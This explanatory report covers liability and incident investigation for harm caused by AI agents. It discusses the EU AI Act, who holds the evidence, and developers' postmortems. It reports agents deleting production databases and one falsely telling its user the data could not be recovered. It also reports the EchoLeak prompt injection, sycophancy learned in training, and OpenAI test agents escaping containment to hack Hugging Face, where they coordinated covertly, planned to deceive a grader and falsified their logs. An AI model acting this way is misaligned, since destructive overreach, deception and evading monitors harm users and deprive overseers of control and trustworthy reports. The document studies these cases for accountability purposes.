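These figures come from Article 99, which sets the same maximum fine for a provider that breaches Article 16 and a deployer that breaches Article 26. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps". The hotel chain's maximum is €15 million in either role, but the developer's falls from €600 million to zero if the hotel chain is the provider. The developer therefore has far more to gain, in fines, from winning the argument about roles. The hotel chain's main concern is the extra work required of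 a provider, which would have included a conformity assessment before it ranked anyone.

None of this depends on why the agent marked down older applicants. The model may have learned a prejudice in training, or it may have inferred from the five-year target that people near retirement were poor candidates. The Act assigns most duties by role, so the party required to correct the system may be unable to do so. If the hotel chain is the provider and the prejudice came from training, the chain can filter the rankings or stop using the agent, but it cannot retrain the model. If the developer is the provider and the target caused the problem, the developer can block such instructions or warn against them, but it does not set the hotel chain's hiring goals.

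The cause still affects which breach a regulator can prove. A prejudice learned in training suggests that the provider failed to control its data or test its product. A target that contradicted the instructions for use suggests a breach by the deployer. Both firms would presumably bring experts to argue about the cause, as they would in a damages case, but any fine would go to the state.

### Who investigates a serious incident?

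A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Discrimination against older applicants could be such a breach.

The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products, as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider normally has 15 days to report, counted from the day when it "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hotel chain takes a week to tell the developer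 about an incident, the two firms could argue about whether the deadline runs from the day the hotel chain found out or the day the developer did.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, includes indirect causes. A provider that blames its customer's targets would therefore struggle to argue that its system did not cause the incident and that there is nothing to report. The hotel chain's target, for example, could harm older applicants only through the agent's rankings. But the provider makes the initial judgement, and it has an interest in finding a causal link unlikely.

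The deployer's duty to inform the authorities as well as the provider limits this power somewhat. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* reports that the draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. A hotel manager who emails the developer on Friday evening could therefore become responsible for the report if the developer has not replied by Saturday evening.

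After reporting, the provider must investigate its own system, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must cooperate with the authorities, but Article 73 does not require an outside investigator. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, if there is one, so the other interested party takes part. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification, so it may have to act on a first report that the provider is allowed to leave incomplete.

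The provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. Read literally, this requirement covers only alterations made in the course of an investigation, so a developer might argue that it doesn't apply to a routine model update. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the requirement more broadly, as a ban on altering the system during the investigation without telling the authorities.

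The ban does not mention deployers. As a deployer, the hotel chain could delete the five-year target on the first morning, and no one could then replay the incident under the original conditions. It would have to keep the logs it controls, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to preserve its instructions to the agent. If the hotel chain counts as the provider, however, the ban covers it.

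National law would generally set the penalty for a provider that reports late under Article 73, because that article is not on Article 99's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A deployer that fails to inform the provider and the authorities breaches Article 26, which is on the list. Firms also face fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading answers to a request, but the Act sets no such penalty for a self-serving diagnosis in a press statement.

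### Model providers and their regulator

The Act's separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) summarises them. All these providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

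A customer rarely becomes the provider of a model by fine-tuning it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the Commission assumes a significant change only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. But the same customer can become the provider of a high-risk *system* by giving it a new purpose, even without changing any weights.

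If an integrator's agent causes a serious incident, the integrator reports on the system to a national authority, and the developer may have to report on the model to the Commission. The integrator and developer could easily name different causes. Both accounts should reach the Commission, since national authorities must notify it of every serious incident.

Where one company makes both the model and the system, the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power to supervise that company, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and regulated products. An unrelated deployer stays under its national authority. In the hotel case, two regulators would therefore each examine a different firm over the same rankings. The AI Office can order access to a system, appoint independent experts and require a firm to retain data. For the companies it supervises, the high ceiling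 on fines applies to breaches of every applicable duty, including the duty to report incidents.

### What applies now

Articles 16, 25 and 26 have been postponed, so no regulator can yet have enforced them. Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, finds a similar gap for people affected by automated decisions. Their right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, but the logging and documentation that could support one are not yet compulsory.

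The guidance is also unfinished. The Act required guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September, and no final version appears to have followed by December 2026. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the deployer's duties.

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after the new dates. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Vendors will have good reason to describe their own updates as minor and their customers' changes as substantial.

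A new rule that applies from 2 December 2026 separates the provider's responsibility from the deployer's. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended for this, or if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for that purpose, so accidental output does not count against the deployer. The word "reproducible" gives both providers and deployers a reason to run the system again and count the results. None of the high-risk duties in Articles 16, 26 and 73 expressly requires them to do this.

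## Who holds the evidence after an AI agent does harm?

Rerunning an AI system and counting the results also requires a record of what the agent read and did the first time. After an incident, several companies usually each hold part of what is needed for a rerun, and some have reasons not to share it.

### The evidence and its holders

In the table, a "safety classifier" is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs. "Hidden reasoning" is the text a model produces before it acts. Developers may show users only part of this text.

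| Evidence | Usual holder | Diagnosis it could support or undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight | Support misalignment if the same act recurs in tests in other settings, and undermine it if the act does not recur |
| Training data and reward design | Developer | Support misalignment if training rewarded similar acts. A clean record weakens that diagnosis but does not exclude it |
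| Model version and change log | Developer; the integrator may know which version it called | Support a fault in the model if the trouble began with an update |
| Safety-classifier records | Developer or integrator | A warning that nobody acted on supports poor configuration or oversight |
| System prompt | Integrator or deployer, sometimes the developer | An instruction that favoured the act supports the incentive explanation, and a clear ban undermines it |
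| Tool permissions | Deployer or integrator | Excessive access supports configuration error. An agent that got around narrow access supports misalignment |
| Activity logs | Integrator and deployer; the developer may hold the model's part | Can support any diagnosis, because they contain what the agent read as well as what it did |
| Hidden reasoning | Developer, sometimes the integrator | A plan to get around a rule supports misalignment, while a false belief about the system supports confusion |
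| Internal targets and staff messages | Deployer | Support the incentive explanation if managers rewarded the act or ignored warnings |
| Third-party service logs | The outside service, such as a cloud host | Support configuration error if a valid password opened too much, but cannot explain why the agent used it |

The developer holds most of the evidence that could establish misalignment, and the deployer holds most of what could establish bad incentives. Each can therefore accuse the other but cannot prove it, and can clear itself only by opening files that might also incriminate it. For example, the energy supplier cannot show that training rewarded the model for tasks that merely looked finished, and the developer cannot show that a manager told staff to stop checking closed complaints.

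Ezell and colleagues group what investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They want firms to log every component of an agent, because faulty code between the model and its tools may have dropped an error message the agent should have received. In their scheme, the agent's reasoning and actions bear on every kind of cause, but system documentation bears only on the system's design, and tool records only on its surroundings. An investigator who receives only the developer's documents will therefore tend to find faults in the design, whatever else went wrong.

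Ezell and colleagues tried their method on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The team could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be confusion, but the second would suggest a problem with what the model had learned to obey. Telling them apart would require the logs and the model's reasoning.

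### Victims who cannot find the operator

The supplier and the developer know who the other is, but a stranger harmed by an agent may know only that some agent did the damage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. That company sees the traffic. The vendor that hosts the model has records of the agent's model calls, tied to a customer account, but does not see what the agent did outside its systems. Neither can link the traffic to those records alone. The same gap delayed efforts to trace the 2026 Hugging Face breach to OpenAI.

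Investigators can already close this gap in single cases, using platform records, financial trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues think there will soon be too many cases to handle this way. They propose that an authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, put distinctive text where the agent will read it. The body would then ask vendors to search their logs for that text within a narrow time window. Each vendor would search privately and could either act on the matching account itself or pass it on.

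In their tests, the search recovered every exact code that reached the model unaltered. For text that an agent might reword, they used combinations of traits such as topic and tone. Searching for at least three of five planted traits found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. If there were 10,000 other conversations in the time window, that would mean about 150 false matches, so this kind of search produces a list of accounts to investigate.

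The method does not work on models that operators host themselves, and it depends on the vendor keeping logs and searching them honestly. It also identifies only the account, so the victim would know whom to contact or sue but not whether to blame the operator's settings or the model.

### PocketOS and Railway

The founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, knew which agent had harmed his company, but the cause was still hard to establish. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers depend on. The agent came from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

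The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the firm's test environment, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an API token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions, and Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation.

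Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed. He blamed Railway for giving the token too many permissions, not requiring confirmation and storing backups on the same volume as the data. He left the model's own responsibility for a later article.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied on X, in a post quoted by Crane: "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals [tests] for this." The company's longer account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is hard to reconcile with his reply. Abdelwahab explains that the interface had always carried out any authenticated command, but concedes that deletions through Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay that this older route lacked, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

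Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* covered the case. ABC News had asked both for comment, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The table lists what each party could probably see, based on its role.

| Party | Probably could see | Probably could not see |
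|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The chat with the agent, its own project rules, the file with the token | Cursor's full instructions to the model, Railway's internal records |
| Railway | The token, the command, its time and the volume | The task, and what the agent read before the command |
| Cursor | Its own instructions and safeguards, and the session if it kept it | How Anthropic trained the model |
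| Anthropic | The weights and training, and the session's text if it kept it | Events at PocketOS or Railway that never entered that text |

Some of the dispute arose because the parties could see different things. Crane reported that the backups were deleted with the volume, and Railway's own documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replied that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also kept disaster copies elsewhere. As a customer, Crane could not have known either of these things.

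Each side was partly right about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by environment, resource or operation. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one project or one environment, and says the right scope existed. But that list includes no ordinary token that can only manage web addresses. If PocketOS needed the token for its live site, even one limited to that environment might have been able to delete the live database.

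Even the size of the loss is unclear from the parties' accounts. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes the recovery as apparently complete. The Deep Dive reports that three months of data are still missing, but it may be repeating Crane's first post, written when he had only a three-month-old backup to restore. Comparing the recovered database with payment records would settle the question.

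Nobody has established why Cursor's safeguards did not stop the command. In his post, Crane does not say whether PocketOS had switched on every safeguard he mentions or had let the agent run commands without approval. No party published a test of how often Claude, or another model, would do the same thing in the same situation. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step, but Railway's records could show only a valid token and a command, so this part of Railway's diagnosis must rest on Crane's account or on inference.

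Outsiders named causes anyway. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-written summary, states that the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Baba Aissa's *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault", 2026) reports that many readers online blamed Crane. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the deletion partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. Neither Crane nor Railway describes such a decision. In both accounts, somebody carelessly left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

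### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as an admission by the agent "on the record, in writing".

Unlike a person who confesses, who may remember what they were thinking, a language model has no reliable access to the computation that led to the command. It answers such a question by generating plausible text from the material in its context, which here included the rules, the record of the deletion and a question from the owner. An explanation written after the act is weaker evidence than reasoning written before it, and Ezell and colleagues warn that even the earlier reasoning does not always match the process behind the act.

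The confession also contains a mistake. The rule it quotes bans destructive *git* commands, which change a store of code, unless the user asks for them, but deleting a database volume at a cloud provider is not a git command. The deletion went against the spirit of the rule, but the lack of any mention of databases could also suggest that somebody wrote the safeguard too narrowly. As Crane quotes it, the confession doesn't mention that possibility, the token or the missing confirmation step.

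A model's training may also make it more likely to apologise. Ezell and colleagues note that people who rate a model's answers may reward agreeable ones over correct ones. In another case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a Claude agent deleted a law professor's syllabus, told the professor "You're right to be angry" and blamed its "own carelessness". Two cases are weak evidence, but the similar apologies after different accidents look more like a style of reply than the result of an investigation.

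Even if the confession is accurate, it suggests that the agent was confused about what it was deleting, not that it had a wrong aim. The log from before the deletion command would be better evidence. If the agent had already read that the volume held production data, its claim to have guessed would be false. An investigator could also edit a copy of the log to show the user ordering the deletion, then ask the model the same question. If the model apologised just as fully, the original apology would tell us almost nothing about the cause.

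### How evidence disappears

Developers delete logs on a schedule. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. An accident like the one at PocketOS may not count as a breach. If the default applied and nobody asked for an extension, Anthropic would have deleted its copy of the session by about 24 May, probably before any lawsuit began. Crane had contacted lawyers by the day after the accident, which may have been early enough to request an extension.

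OpenAI and Anthropic both offer approved customers contracts under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. The deployer or integrator may then hold the only log, and may be embarrassed by what it shows. The search that Chocron and colleagues propose would also fail, since the vendor would have nothing to search. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce incidents such as misuse. That is plausible for fraud, but vetting customers for honesty does little to prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong thing.

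A developer can also change the model, system prompt or classifiers behind a product without changing the product's name. A replay a month later may then test a different system, and if the agent behaves well, that may only mean the developer has fixed the fault. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to give the exact version and developers to keep a log of changes. Repairs to other systems can also make a replay harder. Railway was right to add the 48-hour delay within days, but anyone who wants to replay the deletion now has to rebuild the old interface.

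When a developer retires a model, its customers can no longer run it to test what caused the harm. If the developer still has the weights, it alone can run that test. The developer could solve this problem by keeping the weights and supporting software until legal claims expire and letting another party use them. This is easier with an open-weight model, because the deployer can keep its own copy.

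Even an exact copy of an agent may not repeat a harmful act when rerun, because models usually choose their words partly at random and small differences in computation can change a long task. If the act has probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an act that happens in 1% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that 50 replays will all miss it, and a developer could then truthfully report that it had failed to reproduce the problem. A 95% chance of seeing the act at least once requires about 300 replays. A single replay that reproduces the act shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

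### Reasons for withholding

Some evidence stays private for good reason, because activity logs can contain personal data about people who had nothing to do with the incident. PocketOS's logs, for example, might have included the names of people renting cars. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and fuller logs for investigators who request them. Because the redacted passage may be the one that misled the agent, investigators who have promised confidentiality should be able to read the original.

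Developers also have trade secrets in their training methods and the code around the model, and deployers have them in their business plans. A rival could learn a lot from a published reward design, but an investigator seldom needs to publish it. Ezell and colleagues propose letting outsiders examine the system at the developer's premises, or through a restricted connection, without taking it away.

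Security is the strongest reason to delay disclosure. Details of how a hidden email instruction got past Copilot's defences would have helped attackers before Microsoft fixed the flaw, and details of safety classifiers can help people evade them for much longer. Once a flaw is fixed, there is little reason to withhold details of that specific failure from vetted investigators. However, a regulator with access may lack the expertise to use it, and the public has to trust an analysis it cannot check.

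Finally, firms fear that what they write down or share will become evidence against them. Ezell and colleagues say unclear liability rules are one of the things that discourage full reporting. A careful lawyer might well have told Cursor and Anthropic to say nothing about PocketOS, whatever their logs contained. A court can compel disclosure if somebody sues, but many disputes never reach court.

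A firm's silence is not a reliable sign of guilt when an innocent firm would have good reasons to stay silent and a guilty one can give the same reasons. Refusing to show the records even to an independent investigator who has agreed to keep them confidential is a stronger sign.

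## What causes do developers name, and do outside investigators agree?

Cursor and Anthropic said nothing about PocketOS, but developers sometimes publish postmortems, usually after a failure is in the news. The developer chooses which of its records to describe in them and which cause to put first.

### Five failures in 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the post "relatively thin".

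OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

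OpenAI also admitted that launching the model had been "the wrong call". Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small trial group liked the new version. No test measured sycophancy. Willison compared this second post to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI's account comes closest to admitting misalignment of those that developers published that year, since training had taught the model to please people in ways that OpenAI did not intend. It is also an incentive explanation, because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a target, much as the energy supplier's managers used closed complaints. A developer's target is harder to remove because training builds it into the weights, whereas a deployer can delete a target from a prompt in a morning.

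OpenAI could roll back the model without retraining because it still had the earlier version. Before the rollback, its engineers also rewrote the system prompt, which OpenAI says removed much of the harm. A new prompt can therefore suppress a fault that came from training, so a successful repair does not show what caused the fault. OpenAI could have tested which change did the damage by training versions of the model that each left one change out, but it did not report doing so.

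xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, twice put the cause outside the model. In May 2025 Grok kept raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI wrote on X that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, and it promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not name the person. In July Grok praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed a code update that had fed the bot outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The company added that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

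That claim is too strong, because an instruction to match people's tone does not mention Hitler, and a different model might have followed it without praising him. Since xAI quoted the main instructions, anyone could test them on several other models with the same posts. If those models also produced pro-Nazi replies, xAI's explanation would look sound. If they didn't, Grok's training probably contributed.

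In a case much like PocketOS, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. The customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never be possible, and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. That remedy treats the deletion as a configuration error. But Lemkin reported that the agent had also wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Separating the databases limits the damage from bad commands, but it does not stop the agent from making false statements.

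Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem concerned poor quality, not misconduct. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, one of which sent 16% of requests for one model to the wrong servers in the worst hour. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. In this case the developer had to answer an explanation based on incentives, because a company short of computing power could save money by serving worse answers. The technical detail makes Anthropic's diagnosis more believable, but outsiders cannot inspect the servers to check it.

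| Account | Cause the developer named | Type of cause | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April and May 2025 | Reward signals that together favoured agreement | Training | Return to the earlier version |
| xAI, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions | Employee, acting through the prompt | Review of prompt changes |
| xAI, July 2025 | Old instructions that a code update brought back | Prompt and infrastructure | Removal of the old code |
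| Replit, July 2025 | A live database within the agent's reach | Infrastructure | Separate databases |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Three bugs in the systems that run Claude | Infrastructure | Bug fixes and better quality checks |

Of these developers, only OpenAI named training as a cause. None blamed a contractor or a user, although Amazon blamed its own engineer for the Kiro outage a few months later.

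### OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were involved, and it said so publicly the next day.

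OpenAI had trained the models, set their tasks and built the test environment, so it had no customer to blame. The cause still mattered to its business, because a fault that came from training might also be in its products, while a fault in the test conditions would not affect them.

In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal. This is a fairly flattering diagnosis for OpenAI, because it sells hard-working agents. The company said it had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It also said the incident showed a need for better alignment, but it identified no fault in training and did not mention that hundreds of agents had worked together.

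A week later OpenAI added that the more capable of the two models was an internal research prototype, and that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was accurate, but it covered only the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a different internal model had broken into the company's own systems on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, though OpenAI stressed that the two had received different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

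### What OpenAI found in its training records

The OpenAI report of 26 August names training as a cause much more directly. It calls the agents' behaviour misaligned and attributes it to impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

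The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they had set up. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

Those figures raise a problem that OpenAI does not discuss. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or at least 269, are impossible by the intended route. If they are right, models have produced accepted answers to at least 70 of these tasks, and some of those answers may have been cheats that the scoring missed. The estimate may instead be too high.

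OpenAI also searched its training records. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software by observing how it behaved. The agent instead obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the copy. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden tools increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

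Usually only a developer can produce this kind of evidence, and it would help the developer's opponent in a lawsuit. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But the evidence is hard to reconcile with the report's description of the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Even if the outcome was new, the conditions behind it were common in OpenAI's own records. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, the training process had been rewarding cheating, and more than a fifth of the benchmark had never been solved by any model.

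OpenAI also tried to limit what the diagnosis implied about its products. In a test it designed after the incident, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the system prompt and software that customers use. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and the report mentions no outside check of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, also took part in the attack, although with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI, several of its models had occasionally learned in training to improvise ways of communicating.

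The hundredfold reduction could matter in disputes with customers, many of whom replace the developer's system prompt with their own. If the developer's prompt was suppressing a trained tendency, the developer can say that the customer removed a safeguard, and the customer can reply that the product it bought was safe only with the original wording.

### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

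OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

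OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July onwards. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. It also removed some context on how the research model had been trained. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

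They could not run the research model either, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also prevented them from replaying the incident with it. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that the research model was more likely to attack, because the split depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

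The investigation's scope was lopsided because it included the test as a possible cause of the behaviour but left out the model's training. It also left out the safeguards and OpenAI's own response. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for cheats. OpenAI's account of the training is believable because it is an admission, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it is complete. The day before it agreed to this scope, METR had called for investigators to be able to search training data and test the effect of removing parts of it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

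The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and was often biased toward the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. Its reassuring findings are therefore less trustworthy than its damning ones, although it may also have exaggerated how well the agents cooperated.

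Wijk and colleagues also disclose a non-financial conflict of interest. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and they write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who need a developer's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if they are unpaid.

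| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, August | Wijk and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, at an early stage | Its own systems, including training records | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the research model |
| Who set the limits | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates and could redact; both agreed the questions |
| Motive ascribed to the agents | Getting the test solutions | Cheating by finding the solutions | Learning how the scoring worked |
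| Main causes named | Narrow focus on the test, with safeguards off | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, rewards in training | Impossible tasks, cooperation, long running times |
| Left out | Cooperation between agents, training | A full review of staff decisions | Training, safeguards, OpenAI's response |

### Stealing answers or fooling the examiner

OpenAI says in both of its accounts that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scoring worked. "Motive" here means the reason that appears in an agent's reasoning before it acts.

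Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers that ExploitGym required. They did not just submit them, because they expected a second check in which a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. They looked for ways to deceive that grader and treated Hugging Face as a possible source of clues about it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and as the investigators understand it, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

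The incident involved both confusion and a wrong aim, because the agents misunderstood the scoring and responded by planning a deception. Their instructions told them to use only the intended method, which weakens the argument that they merely did as they were told. But OpenAI's scoring rewarded any correct answer, which conflicted with those instructions, much as a target for closing complaints would conflict with an instruction to resolve them properly.

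The right fix also depends on the agents' motive. If agents only want the answers, a developer can hide the answers better. If they are trying to mislead whoever checks their work, the problem is wider, because the same habit could defeat other checks. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automatic grader, never people. OpenAI likewise reports little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

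The two August reports seem to disagree about whether the tampering worked. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which agents had falsified small parts of the record as an experiment. The reports may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may mean that its monitors could still see what had happened. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the discrepancy. Resolving it matters because any later diagnosis depends on those logs.

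Adrien Carreira, who worked on the postmortem at Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping what it could do. Fortune went further and suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts contradict that suggestion. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they expected it to help the group. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did on its servers, but OpenAI held the records of their reasoning.

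### "Rogue AI" and the people who ran the test

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the breach a "rogue AI incident". The phrase leaves out decisions by people at OpenAI, who switched off safeguards, used a benchmark that included impossible tasks, and let some agents run for days.

OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents began to get out again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance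 of the messages between agents at the time.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts these missed signals first, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it limited its report to technical lessons. It is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine that handling. Outsiders have therefore examined the human decisions less than any other part of the incident.

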